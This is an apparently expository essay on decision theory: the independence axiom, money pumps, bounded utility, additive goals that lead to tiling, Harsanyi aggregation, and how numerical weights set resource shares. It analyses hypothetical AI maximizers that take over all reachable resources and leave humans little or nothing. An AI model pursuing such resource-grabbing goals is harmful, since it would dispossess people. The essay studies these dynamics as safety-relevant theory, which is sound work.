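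Whether Allais's choices are reasonable is a harder question. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, they are, because tickets 12–100 make up most of a guaranteed million in the first choice and pay nothing in the second. A defender of independence can answer that getting nothing feels worse after passing up a sure million. If so, the two ways of getting nothing are different outcomes, and the choices don't violate the axiom. This probably explains much of what people do, but it wouldn't explain someone who made the same choices on behalf of a charity and knew she would never learn the result.

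### Fairness between worlds

The economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known example about fairness in 1967, as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. In one version, a doctor has a single indivisible dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. Giving the dose to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, but tossing a coin seems better than either because it gives both patients a chance. Independence rules this out, since it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as each of them. The doctor prefers (Ann, Ben) and (Ben, Ann) to (Ann, Ann) and (Ben, Ben), which is the same pattern as wanting different fruit on heads and tails.

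The usual reply is that we have described the outcomes in too little detail. "Ben gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the dose because the doctor picked him" are different outcomes, and the doctor can give the fair one a higher utility, so she maximizes expected utility after all. *What is Risk Aversion?* develops a related idea more systematically, by letting an agent's utility depend on the chances as well as on what finally happens. Attitudes to risk then become desires about how chances are distributed. Buchak thinks redescribing outcomes can't successfully defend expected utility theory.

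Redescription restores the sum, but the parts are no longer self-contained. To score the world in which Ben gets the dose, the doctor has to know that Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way. If we may redescribe outcomes whenever a sum fails, no choice could count as breaking independence. The claim that a goal is decomposable over worlds would then be as empty as it is when we treat an entire outcome as one part. The reply is much more convincing when people would care about the added detail anyway, as Ben plausibly does about whether he had a fair chance.

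Scott Garrabrant rejects independence for the sake of fairness. His proposal uses geometric averages, which multiply instead of adding. The geometric average of two equally likely values is the square root of their product, so a coin toss between 1 and 100 has a geometric average of 10. Taken alone, this is expected utility in disguise. The logarithm of a geometric average is the ordinary average of the logarithms:

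log(u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂) = p₁ log u₁ + p₂ log u₂.

An agent that ranks lotteries by the geometric average of its wealth makes the same choices as one that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, so it obeys independence.

Garrabrant's proposal goes further because it nests one kind of average inside another. It takes several utility functions, finds the ordinary expected value of each one, and then takes the geometric average of the results. His example is a married couple. Alice would like to move to Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger wish to move to Boston. Bob may also get an important job in California. With invented utilities, the couple's situation might look like this:

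| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 2.45 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 4.47 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the couple choose Boston. Suppose instead there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job in California, and they must choose where to go if he doesn't. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, so the geometric average is about 4.44. With Boston as the fallback, they expect 2 and 8.6, and the average is about 4.15. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options changes their preference from Boston to Atlanta, which violates independence. The couple reason that Bob does so well in the California worlds that Alice should get her way in the others.

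If there is only one utility function, the outer average has no effect and Garrabrant's rule reduces to expected utility. With several, the rule can rank a coin toss above each of its outcomes, as Diamond's doctor does. An agent with many separate values might treat those values the way Garrabrant's couple treat each other, so this kind of fairness doesn't require more than one person.

### Can one exploit an agent that breaks independence?

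Defenders of the axioms often appeal to money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one even though together they are sure to leave it worse off. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has A, it will trade A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A, which leaves it with A again but less money.

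One can set a similar trap for an agent that breaks independence. Suppose the follower of Buchak's theory from the ticket example holds the risky million. She values it at 0.9901 and the sure million at 1, so she pays a dollar to swap the risky million for the sure one. The organizer then draws a ticket and announces only whether it is one of the first eleven.

If it isn't, she gets a million dollars, which the risky million would have paid her anyway, and she has wasted a dollar. If it is, she can keep her sure million or take a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she pays another dollar for it. She now has the same gamble she would have had without trading, minus two dollars. She would have done better by refusing both trades, whichever ticket came up.

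Dai doubted that money pumps could support independence, because he thought an agent generally needs circular preferences to be exploited by one. The ticket-holder's preferences are never circular at any one moment, but she still loses money because her ranking changes once tickets 12–100 are eliminated.

According to *On The Independence Axiom*, Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must obey independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what is still possible. But an agent can also avoid the trap by continuing to care about possibilities that are no longer open, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute ticket-holder pays for the sure million and then declines the second trade, because she made her plan considering all hundred tickets. Similarly, if Bob doesn't get the job, Garrabrant's couple move to Atlanta as planned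 and won't pay a penny to switch to Boston.

The difficulty with resolute choice is that the ticket-holder has to turn down a gamble she would choose if she faced it for the first time. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, and finds the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling.

*On The Independence Axiom* also claims that an agent is safe if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them. This seems wrong. Suppose the ticket-holder already has the sure million and knows that she will get a free offer to swap it for the gamble if her ticket is one of the first eleven. She foresees that she would accept, which would leave her with the risky million. So she would pay a dollar to have the offer cancelled, even though she could keep the sure million for free by saying no.

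Even a compelling argument about rationality might not let us predict what AIs will do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this point in *There are no coherence theorems*. People who write about AI safety often claim that certain theorems prove that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue strategies that are worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none. Thornley examines the theorems they cite and finds that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but it doesn't cover exploitation.

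Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but *There are no coherence theorems* points out that their conclusions aren't theorems. They depend on substantive assumptions about the agent, which might be false. For instance, an agent might have no preference between A and B, and none between B and a slightly worse version of A. It could then trade A for B, and B for the worse version. But it can prevent this by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that even if advanced AIs will avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that they will act as if maximizing expected utility.

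A capable AI will probably avoid needlessly losing money, at least in situations it often meets. That gives it a reason to obey independence if it reconsiders every decision from scratch. If it keeps to its plans instead, it can avoid the same losses with a goal that doesn't add up value across possible worlds.

### How one improbable world can dominate

If there is no limit on how good a world can be, adding across worlds can favor a tiny chance of enormous value over a much smaller value that is certain. For example, a 1 in 10⁹ chance of a value of 10¹⁵, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁶, a thousand times as much as a certain value of 1,000. An AI whose utility was the number of squiggles would give up a guaranteed 1,000 squiggles for this chance, even though it would almost certainly end up with none.

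Under Buchak's theory, the problem returns once the prize is large enough. With r(p) = p², the long shot is worth only 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹⁵ = 0.001, but the agent would take it if the prize were greater than 10²¹. If utility has no upper limit and the risk function gives any weight to a given probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the agent take the chance.

A bounded utility function solves the problem directly because it has a ceiling. If no world can be worth more than M, a world with probability p can't contribute more than p × M to expected utility. Suppose x squiggles have a utility of 10⁶ × x/(x + 10⁶), which keeps rising but never reaches a million. A thousand squiggles for certain are worth about 999. The 1 in 10⁹ chance of 10¹⁵ squiggles is worth about 0.001, so the agent takes the thousand, although it still prefers more squiggles to fewer.

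Unbounded utility also leads to infinite sums. Suppose a lottery offers a ½ chance of a utility of 2, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility contributes 1, so the total is infinite, and the lottery is better than any of its possible prizes. Continuity then fails, because any chance of playing this lottery, however small, is also worth an infinite amount. Garrabrant probably had such difficulties in mind when he objected to the unlimited goals in Ngo's first draft. *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids them by considering only lotteries with a finite number of outcomes.

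### Adding across worlds and tiling

The AI with the oak tree maximizes expected utility and gains nothing from a second oak. Another AI might even prefer not to have extra copies. Suppose it gives a world a utility of 1 if it contains exactly one statue and 0 otherwise. A plan with a 90% chance of producing one statue, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of 0.9, while a plan certain to fill the galaxy with statues has an expected utility of 0. This AI would destroy a second statue if it found one. So adding up value across possible worlds isn't sufficient for tiling.

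It isn't necessary either. Consider an AI that follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², and whose utility is the number of squiggles in the universe. Its goal doesn't add up across worlds. Suppose it knows that one plan will produce a million squiggles and another will produce 10⁴⁰. Each plan leads to a single world with probability 1, and since r(1) = 1, the AI values each plan at the number of squiggles it produces. It therefore chooses the plan that fills the universe. Even if it were somewhat unsure of the numbers, it would still choose that plan as long as the plan was sure to produce more squiggles than the other.

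## Adding up value across space

An AI that only wants more squiggles will prefer a universe full of them. An agent that could build many different things needs a separate argument. If its goal adds up over everything it builds, a short calculation shows that it will build only one kind of thing, and often that this thing will be small.

### Why one design takes everything

Suppose the agent has an amount R of some resource, such as energy, and can build copies of various designs. Each copy of design i costs cᵢ and is worth vᵢ, wherever it is and whatever else exists. If the agent builds nᵢ copies of each design, it gets a total of

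v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + … , subject to c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … ≤ R.

If each copy of design i takes cᵢ resources and has value vᵢ, then s resources produce s/cᵢ copies, worth s × vᵢ/cᵢ in total. So the agent only needs to compare vᵢ/cᵢ, the value each design gives per unit of resource. Moving resources from a design with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio always increases the total. The ratios stay the same however many copies exist, so the agent puts all its resources into the design with the highest ratio.

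For example, let R be 1,000,000. A clock is worth 10 and uses 5 units of resource, so it gives a value of 2 per unit. A squiggle is worth only 1 but uses 0.1 units, so it gives 10 per unit.

| Plan | Clocks | Squiggles | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clocks | 200,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Half the resources on each | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Only squiggles | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

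The size of the lead makes no difference. If clocks gave 9.99 per unit of resource, the agent still wouldn't build any. It would be indifferent between mixtures only if the two ratios were exactly equal.

The calculation assumes a single resource. If clocks need iron, squiggles need carbon, and the agent can't turn iron into carbon or carbon into iron, it will build both. In general, with k scarce resources, at least one optimal plan uses at most k designs (ignoring fractions of a copy). The agent would also need factories and spacecraft, so it would fill the universe with copies only to the extent that resources were left over.

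Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a very good future, draws the same conclusion about moral views. If value is linear in resources and adds up across space and time, the best possible outcome is a single "value-efficient" arrangement repeated as many times as possible. On such a view, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

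Forethought also thinks that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than nearly all the others. One piece of evidence is a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could experience, but tiling doesn't depend on a fat tail, because the agent ignores the second-best design even if it is 99% as good. The tail matters to anyone whose values differ slightly from the agent's. They lose very little if, by their own values, the agent's favourite design is 99% as good as theirs, but nearly everything if it is a thousandth as good.

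### What "numbers matter" means

The commenter who offered a shorter version of Ngo's argument made it conditional on numbers mattering. In the calculation above, this means that v is the same for every copy, so the millionth squiggle adds as much value as the first. The AI with the oak tree doesn't meet this condition.

Adding up value across space explains why an agent would repeat one thing, but whether the copies would be tiny depends on how value changes with size. Shrinking a design saves resources, but this only helps if its value falls by a smaller proportion than the resources it uses. That is true of the goals Yudkowsky had in mind, which give one point per thing whatever its size. If doubling the size of a thing instead doubles the resources it uses and quadruples its value, the agent will build the largest thing it can. Minds might be a little like this, because half a brain may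 be able to do much less than half of what a whole one can. Forethought leaves open whether the best arrangement would be a planet that lasts for an epoch or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

A goal can also give less weight to later copies. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* describes a "glider maximizer", an agent that lives inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. The agent counts the gliders at each moment in the region it can influence, and discounts later moments by a constant factor per step. If the factor is 0.9, a glider ten steps from now counts about 0.35 times as much as a glider now. The total has an upper limit because the weight on later gliders shrinks faster than the region grows. But one more glider at any moment still raises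 the total, so this kind of limit doesn't make the agent leave space for other things.

### Curving the total changes only gambles

Any utility function that always increases with the total value leaves the plans in the same order, as long as the agent knows what each plan will produce. Making utility rise more slowly than the total therefore doesn't make the agent less extreme. If utility is the square root of the total, for example, the three plans in the table have utilities of about 1,414, 2,449 and 3,162, so the agent still builds only squiggles.

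The square root does change which gambles the agent takes, although with or without it the agent would fill whatever share of the universe it got with squiggles. This agent would accept a sure quarter of the universe in place of an even chance of all of it, just as a coin toss between $0 and $100 was worth a sure $25 to someone with a square-root utility. An agent whose utility was the total itself would require at least half.

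If an agent's utility has a cap that it can reach, the agent has no use for further resources once it reaches the cap. If its utility keeps rising towards a ceiling without reaching it, the agent still prefers the full universe whenever getting it is certain.

### When further copies are worth less

The square root has a much larger effect if we apply it to each design separately. Suppose cubes and spheres take the same resources to make, and that n cubes are worth 2√n while n spheres are worth √n. After a million cubes, another cube adds only about 0.001, while the first sphere would add 1. The agent does best when one more cube and one more sphere would add the same amount. The next cube adds about 1/√(number of cubes), and the next sphere adds about 1/(2√(number of spheres)). These are equal when there are four times as many cubes as spheres, so cubes get 80% of the resources and spheres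 20%. With enough resources for a million objects, this split is worth about 2,236, compared with 2,000 for cubes alone.

Small things also lose much of their advantage. If n clocks are worth 10√n and n squiggles are worth √n, the agent puts two thirds of its resources into clocks. Squiggles still take fewer resources to make, but doubling their number now multiplies their value by only about 1.4.

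The cube-and-sphere goal is additive over designs but not over regions, because a cube on Mars is worth less if there are already cubes on Venus. The result that one design takes everything therefore doesn't hold for this goal. But another copy always adds some value, so the agent would be no more likely to leave anyone a planet than if it valued only one pattern.

It also matters what counts as a copy. If engraving a serial number on a cube made it a new design, every cube would be the first of its kind and worth 2. The agent could then fill the universe with cubes that differ only in their serial numbers. *Seq Rerun In Praise of Boredom*, a summary of an older essay by Yudkowsky, makes a similar point that people get tired of playing the same video game level repeatedly and don't want a change in the shade of the pixels to count as a different game. A goal that rewards variety will only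 produce variety in our sense if it uses something like our standard of similarity.

### Relations between regions

Some goals depend on how different regions compare. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who cares how much pleasure she and her three friends have, and wants them all to have the same amount. She prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but prefers (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether she prefers the last friend to have 2 or 8 depends on what the others have, so no sum of separate scores can represent her preferences.

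Suppose an agent wanted neighbouring planets to match. Its goal wouldn't add up across space, but it would still make every planet alike. If it wanted neighbouring planets to differ, it could alternate between two kinds, like the squares of a chessboard. That would still be tiling, with a pair of planets as the repeated unit. To rule out tiling, a goal has to penalize repetition at any distance.

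### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky's best-known example of such a missing preference is in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He describes a mind with almost all human values except boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one highly optimized experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. That future would seem almost worthless to us, even though the mind's idea of a good experience might be very close to ours.

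*Value is Fragile* answers the obvious objection that any capable mind needs boredom to avoid missing better options. It appeals to the trade-off between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far). Suppose a mind has a million hours and spends a thousand of them trying a different experience each hour. It can then spend the other 999,000 hours on the best one. It explored because it wanted to find something good, so it has no reason to continue once further searching is unlikely to find an improvement worth the time. Humans, by contrast, want novelty even when they don't expect it to lead to anything better.

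This answer shows that usefulness alone won't give an agent human boredom. Yudkowsky's further claim, that the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers would settle into repetition, is harder to defend. A utility function can score whole histories and give varied ones a high score. If we picked a score for each possible history at random, the agent's favourite would usually be an arbitrary history with no pattern. Repetition is the typical result only if we give more weight to simple goals, especially additive ones, and that weighting was the most disputed part of Ngo's argument.

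Boredom might not prevent tiling either. A person who would hate to live the same day twice may not mind if a stranger in another galaxy has a day just like hers. Suppose an agent wants each life to be varied but adds up value across lives. It will find the varied life that produces the most value per unit of resource and fill the universe with copies of it.

### How a large background restores the sum

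An agent can avoid the tiling result if the value of a copy depends on what else exists. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that this exception often fails when the agent can't influence most of what exists. The paper studies moral views that rank worlds by how well off the individuals in them are. It proves that many views that don't add up value give nearly the same verdicts as views that do, provided there is a large enough background population that one's choices don't affect.

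Average value is the simplest case. Suppose N things with an average value of c exist whatever the agent does, and the agent adds n copies worth v each. The new average is

(Nc + nv)/(N + n) = c + n(v − c)/(N + n).

If N is much larger than n, the denominator is almost exactly N, so each copy raises the average by about (v − c)/N. The second million copies then add about as much as the first million. An agent that cares about the average therefore acts as if it were adding up v − c for every copy. Philosophers call this additive view critical-level utilitarianism, because under it a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c.

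We can apply this to the clocks and squiggles with their original values of 10 and 1. With no background, an agent that wants the highest average builds clocks, and a single clock is as good as 200,000. If there is a background of worthless things, c is 0. Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for how large the background must be before the average agrees with the sum, which here is 2,250,000 things. At that size, 200,000 clocks and 10 million squiggles both raise the average to about 0.82, and with any larger background the agent prefers the squiggles. If the background contains a billion things, the squiggles raise the average by almost five times as much as the clocks, which is nearly the ratio of their totals.

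The average quality of the background also affects which design the agent tiles with. If that average is 0.9 instead of 0, each squiggle is only 0.1 better than average, while each clock is 9.1 better. The gain per unit of resource is 1 for squiggles and 1.82 for clocks, so with a very large background the agent still tiles, but it builds only clocks.

The same thing happens with many other views because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views on which extra lives matter less as the population grows, and for several views that care about equality. Geometric rank-discounting, however, doesn't become additive. It ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies the weight by a fixed fraction at each step. With enough people in between, someone slightly better off gets almost no weight compared with someone slightly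 worse off, so a tiny benefit to the worse-off person can outweigh an enormous benefit to the better-off one.

A background of value beyond an agent's reach can also undo the effect of the square root on gambles. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the value of the whole universe, and the background is already worth 100 times as much as everything the agent could build. To give up an even chance of building all of it, the agent would need a guarantee of about 49.9% of it, rather than the quarter it would accept with no background. An agent that simply adds up value would need 50%. Forethought makes the same point about moral views that put a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. It doesn't apply to views that put the ceiling on the difference we make, because nothing outside our influence counts towards that ceiling.

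### An agent that controls most of its world

The theorem applies only if the background is large compared with what the agent can change. Tarsney and Thomas define the background as whatever is guaranteed to exist at each level of welfare, whichever option the agent chooses. For a person deciding how to spend a million dollars, that includes nearly everyone alive. For an AI that could take apart every star within reach, it includes little besides the past and whatever is too far away to affect.

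Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year, for 66 million years. But they also cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilization spread across space could support 10⁵² lives if it used digital minds, which would make the number of animals that have ever lived on Earth negligible by comparison.

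An example shows what happens in between, using the question of how much welfare the present generation should give up to make an existential catastrophe less likely. It assumes that 10¹⁰ people are alive now, that 10¹⁷ people will live later if there is no catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe is one half. Average welfare is 1 for the present population, 2 for the future population and 0 for the background population. The figures below show how much average welfare is worth giving up per unit of probability, so a figure of 4,000 means it is worth giving up 0.004 to lower the probability by one in a million.

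| Size of background | Maximizing the average | Adding up |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2 | 20 million |
| 10¹³ | about 4,000 | 20 million |
| 10²⁰ | about 20 million | 20 million |

A background of 10¹³ is a thousand times the present population, and it makes the future matter much more under the average view. But the two views don't agree until the background is also much larger than the future population.

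An AI that wanted the highest average would be in a similar position. It would get half of the possible improvement when its copies matched the background in number, and 90% when they outnumbered it nine to one. If the only background were about 10¹⁸ past animals, it could get 90% of the improvement with around 10¹⁹ copies, a tiny fraction of what it could build. It would still prefer to build more if there were no downside, since each further copy slightly reduces the past's weight in the average, but a small downside would be enough to stop it. It would also care mainly about the value of each copy, so it would choose clocks over squiggles.

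Distant places might provide a larger background. According to Tarsney and Thomas, the whole universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If civilizations arise in many places, at least 99% of them should be out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas call such civilizations entirely speculative and have much less confidence in this background than in the one from Earth's past.

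Even a vast background has no effect if the agent's goal doesn't count it. A goal could cover only the region the agent can still affect, like the goals about "our lightcone" that Ngo describes. Tarsney and Thomas argue against restricting moral views in this way, partly because it creates pointless conflicts. In their example, two agents at different times each want the highest average welfare in their own future. The earlier agent creates a person with a welfare of −1 instead of one with a welfare of 0, because only the unhappy person will still be alive when the later agent chooses. This leads the later agent to create three people with a welfare of 5 instead of one with a welfare of 6. Both agents would have preferred the three people without the unhappy one. That is a good reason for people not to hold such a view, but it doesn't show that training would never produce an AI with such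 a goal.

The background also has to contain the kind of thing the agent values. Suppose a trillion cubes and a trillion spheres already exist beyond the agent's reach, and it values n cubes at 2√n and n spheres at √n, as before. One more cube is now worth about twice as much as one more sphere, and this ratio changes very slowly as the agent makes more cubes, so it spends everything on cubes until it has made about three trillion. But if cubes and spheres are odd patterns that nobody else has any reason to make, the agent starts from zero and again divides its resources 80 to 20 between cubes and spheres.

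## What numerical weights do when a goal has several components

An agent that gives cubes twice the weight of spheres makes only cubes if value is linear in quantity, but spends a fifth of its resources on spheres if value grows with the square root of quantity. So we can't work out what an agent will do from its weights alone. People often overlook this when they assume that a powerful AI that puts a small weight on humans would give us a small share of the universe. We might get roughly that share, far less, or nothing.

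### From adding across worlds to adding across components

Talking about a component's weight only makes sense if the components add up. Harsanyi's theorem is the main formal reason to expect this of an agent that maximizes expected utility, and it applies to the components of one agent's goal as well as to the members of a society. Suppose the agent would still maximize expected utility if it cared about only one component, whichever one that was. Suppose also that it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they are equally good for every component. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of the components' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

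*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves this with an example of two people dividing fruit. The same steps work for a gardener who cares about flowers and vegetables. Each crop has a utility of 0 if it fails and 1 if it is perfect, and the whole garden has a utility of 0 if both crops fail and 1 if both are perfect. Suppose she thinks perfect flowers with no vegetables are exactly as good as a 40% chance that both crops are perfect and a 60% chance that both fail. She thinks perfect vegetables with no flowers are as good as a 60% chance that both are perfect and a 40% chance that both fail. How good are middling flowers (0.5) together with good vegetables (0.8)?

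She is offered two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss decides whether she gets both the flowers and the vegetables or neither. In the second, heads gives her only the flowers and tails gives her only the vegetables. Both lotteries give her a half chance of each, so they are equally good for each component of her goal, and she must be indifferent between them.

Middling flowers are as good for the flower component as a 50% chance of perfect ones, so on their own they are worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to her. Good vegetables on their own are worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second lottery is worth half the sum of these, or 0.34. The first lottery is worth the same, and that is half of what the two crops are worth together. So the two crops together are worth 0.68, which is the weighted sum 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8.

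As with the pair of shoes, she need not be indifferent between the two lotteries if the components interact. She would prefer the first if she needed both crops for the same wedding, and the second if she just wanted something to show for the year. An AI need not be indifferent either, however intelligent it is.

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato sets out how further assumptions restrict the weights. Without them, a weight can be negative, as when a gardener wants her flowers to fail. To rule out negative weights, we have to assume that she finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever it is at least as good for every component. For every weight to be positive, she must also strictly prefer a lottery that is better for one component and no worse for the rest. The weights are unique, apart from a change of scale, if each component can gain or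 lose while the others are unaffected. If flowers and vegetables always did equally well, for example, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would lead to the same choices as 0.7 and 0.3.

A trained network is unlikely to meet such conditions exactly, but it may not have to. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025), the whole's utility is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the conditions linking them nearly hold. The gap is at most half the permitted violation, so violations of up to 0.02 leave the whole's utility within 0.01 of some weighted sum. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) extends the theorem to agents that can't compare every pair of lotteries. Such an agent has, roughly, a set of weightings instead of one.

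Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount the economist Amartya Sen's objection that Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics. One version of the objection is that the utilities in the theorems only describe choices between gambles, so adding them up needn't mean adding up anyone's welfare. This matters less if we only want to predict what an AI will do, but then we need to know how each component's utility depends on quantity, which the theorems don't specify.

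Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't show that one component can swamp the others. The philosopher Nebel made this point in a comment about "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain so much from resources that a utilitarian would give them everything. For one term to outweigh any combination of the others, its utility has to be unbounded, and the theorem's premises don't imply that it is.

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale it multiplies. If the gardener scored perfect vegetables at 100 points instead of 1, she could lower their weight from 0.6 to 0.006 and make exactly the same choices. The claim that an AI gives human welfare "a weight of one millionth" is therefore incomplete without a definition of one unit of human welfare and one unit of everything else.

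### What a weight buys

Suppose an agent divides a fixed budget between two components with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and a unit of each costs the same. If both components are linear, the first gets the whole budget, because each unit of it adds 0.51 instead of 0.49. If the price of the second component halves, the same money buys two units of it and adds 0.98, so the second gets the whole budget. A much smaller price change could also reverse the result, even though the agent's values stay the same.

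If the goal is 0.51 ln(x) + 0.49 ln(y), the agent spends 51% of its budget on the first component and 49% on the second. The next unit of money spent on a component adds to the goal that component's weight divided by the amount already spent on it. The agent does best when these gains are equal, which happens only when spending is proportional to weight. Halving the second component's cost doesn't change the split, but the agent gets twice as much for its 49%.

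With square roots, each component's share is proportional to the square of its weight, so the budget splits about 52 to 48. Squaring matters much more when the weights are far apart. A component with a weight 1,000 times smaller gets about a millionth of the budget, compared with about a thousandth under logarithms. Cost also matters, but less than in the linear case. Halving the cost of the second component raises its share from 48% to about 65%.

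If x units of a component are worth its weight times xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, and a unit of each component takes the same amount of resources, then the optimal shares are proportional to the weights raised to the power 1/(1 − a). The closer a is to 1, the more a small difference in weight affects the shares.

| Value of x units, before weighting | Shares follow | Split for weights 0.51 and 0.49 | Share of a component with 1,000 times less weight |
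|---|---|---|---|
| x | The larger weight takes all | 100 to 0 | 0 |
| x^0.9 | Tenth power of the weights | 60 to 40 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| √x | Squares of the weights | 52 to 48 | about a millionth |
| ln(x) | The weights themselves | 51 to 49 | about a thousandth |
| −1/x | Square roots of the weights | 50.5 to 49.5 | about 3% |

The second row is nearly linear, since doubling the quantity multiplies the value by about 1.87 instead of 2. An agent with this goal would never completely drop the component with the smaller weight, but 10⁻³⁰ of the budget could easily be too little to make even one of anything. In the last row, value approaches a ceiling as the quantity grows, and a component with a weight 1,000 times smaller still gets a noticeable share of the budget.

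All these goals are sums over their components. If the components are instead complements, meaning that they are useful only together, none is dropped however the weights are set. For example, the number of bicycles a workshop can build is the smaller of 1 × frames and ½ × wheels. If a frame costs the same as a wheel and the workshop can afford 300 parts, it should buy 100 frames and 200 wheels, spending twice as much on wheels even though they have half the weight. Complementarity keeps one component from being neglected in favor of another, but it doesn't protect anything outside the goal, so an AI whose goal was to make bicycles could still fill the universe with them.

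### When the weights are probabilities

An agent that is unsure which of two goals is right can use the probability it assigns to each as that goal's weight. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) uses an agent like this to examine Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it.

A robot can move left or right along a short row of squares. It assigns a 50.1% probability to the goal of earning a point for each turn in the left-hand square, and 49.9% to the goal of earning points in the right-hand square instead. It goes left and stays there forever, although the other goal is almost as likely to be correct. Armstrong argues that even someone who cared only about the right-hand square would have agreed to this policy before learning which goal was more probable. Each side had an equal chance of being the favourite, and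 moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle.

According to Armstrong, people find such results disturbing because they know their own values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both. He therefore changes the robot's reward so that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(ln(n) + 1) instead of 1. The robot also gives later turns less weight, so that it has a best plan. It will now keep returning to both squares forever, as long as neither probability is zero.

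The robot may take a very long time to move to the right-hand square, though. If it is 99% confident in the left-hand square, another turn there is worth at least as much as any turn on the right until ln(n) + 1 reaches 99, which takes more than 10⁴² turns. Diminishing returns guarantee that a component with a small weight eventually gets something, but when returns diminish this slowly, that would happen only after everyone is gone.

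Armstrong also adds squares that serve both goals. One of them earns 0.7 points under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand goal. At 50.1% confidence in the left-hand goal, the robot expects about 0.6 points per turn there, compared with 0.501 in the left-hand square, so it chooses the compromise even though everything is linear. It would return to the left-hand square if its confidence in the left-hand goal rose above 62.5%.

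Interactions can also make things worse for the lighter component. In another version, a square earns 1.5 points under the left-hand goal and loses 0.1 points under the right-hand goal, and the robot goes there too. A linear agent will damage a component with slightly less weight, not just neglect it, whenever the gain elsewhere is large enough. No choice of weights or curves helps a component that the goal leaves out.

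### How growth beats weight

So far both components have had the same curve. When the curves differ, the size of the budget can matter more than the weights. Consider the goal

U = 1000 ln(x) + 0.001y,

with a budget of 10¹² units and a cost of one unit for each x or y. The first component has a million times the weight of the second. The next unit of x adds 1000/x, which falls to 0.001 when x reaches a million. After that, another unit of y always adds more. So x stops at a million, and y takes the other 99.9999% of the budget.

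With a budget of 500,000, the same agent would spend everything on x. Anyone who tested it only with budgets below a million would see no sign of the second component, because y would never be worth buying. They might reasonably conclude that the agent had a single, satiable goal, and would then be badly wrong about what it would do with the resources of a galaxy.

The first component would receive more of the budget if its returns diminished more slowly. If it were 1000√x, for example, it would receive 2.5 × 10¹¹ units, a quarter of the budget, but it would still get no more in a larger universe. Whenever one component is linear and the other has marginal returns that shrink towards zero, the linear component receives nearly all of a large enough budget.

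The component that flattens out still gets its million units, and gets them first, because they are the best use of the first million units the agent has. So a satiable component may receive a very small share of the universe and still be well satisfied, if a million units is enough to achieve it.

### Does one insatiable component make the whole goal insatiable?

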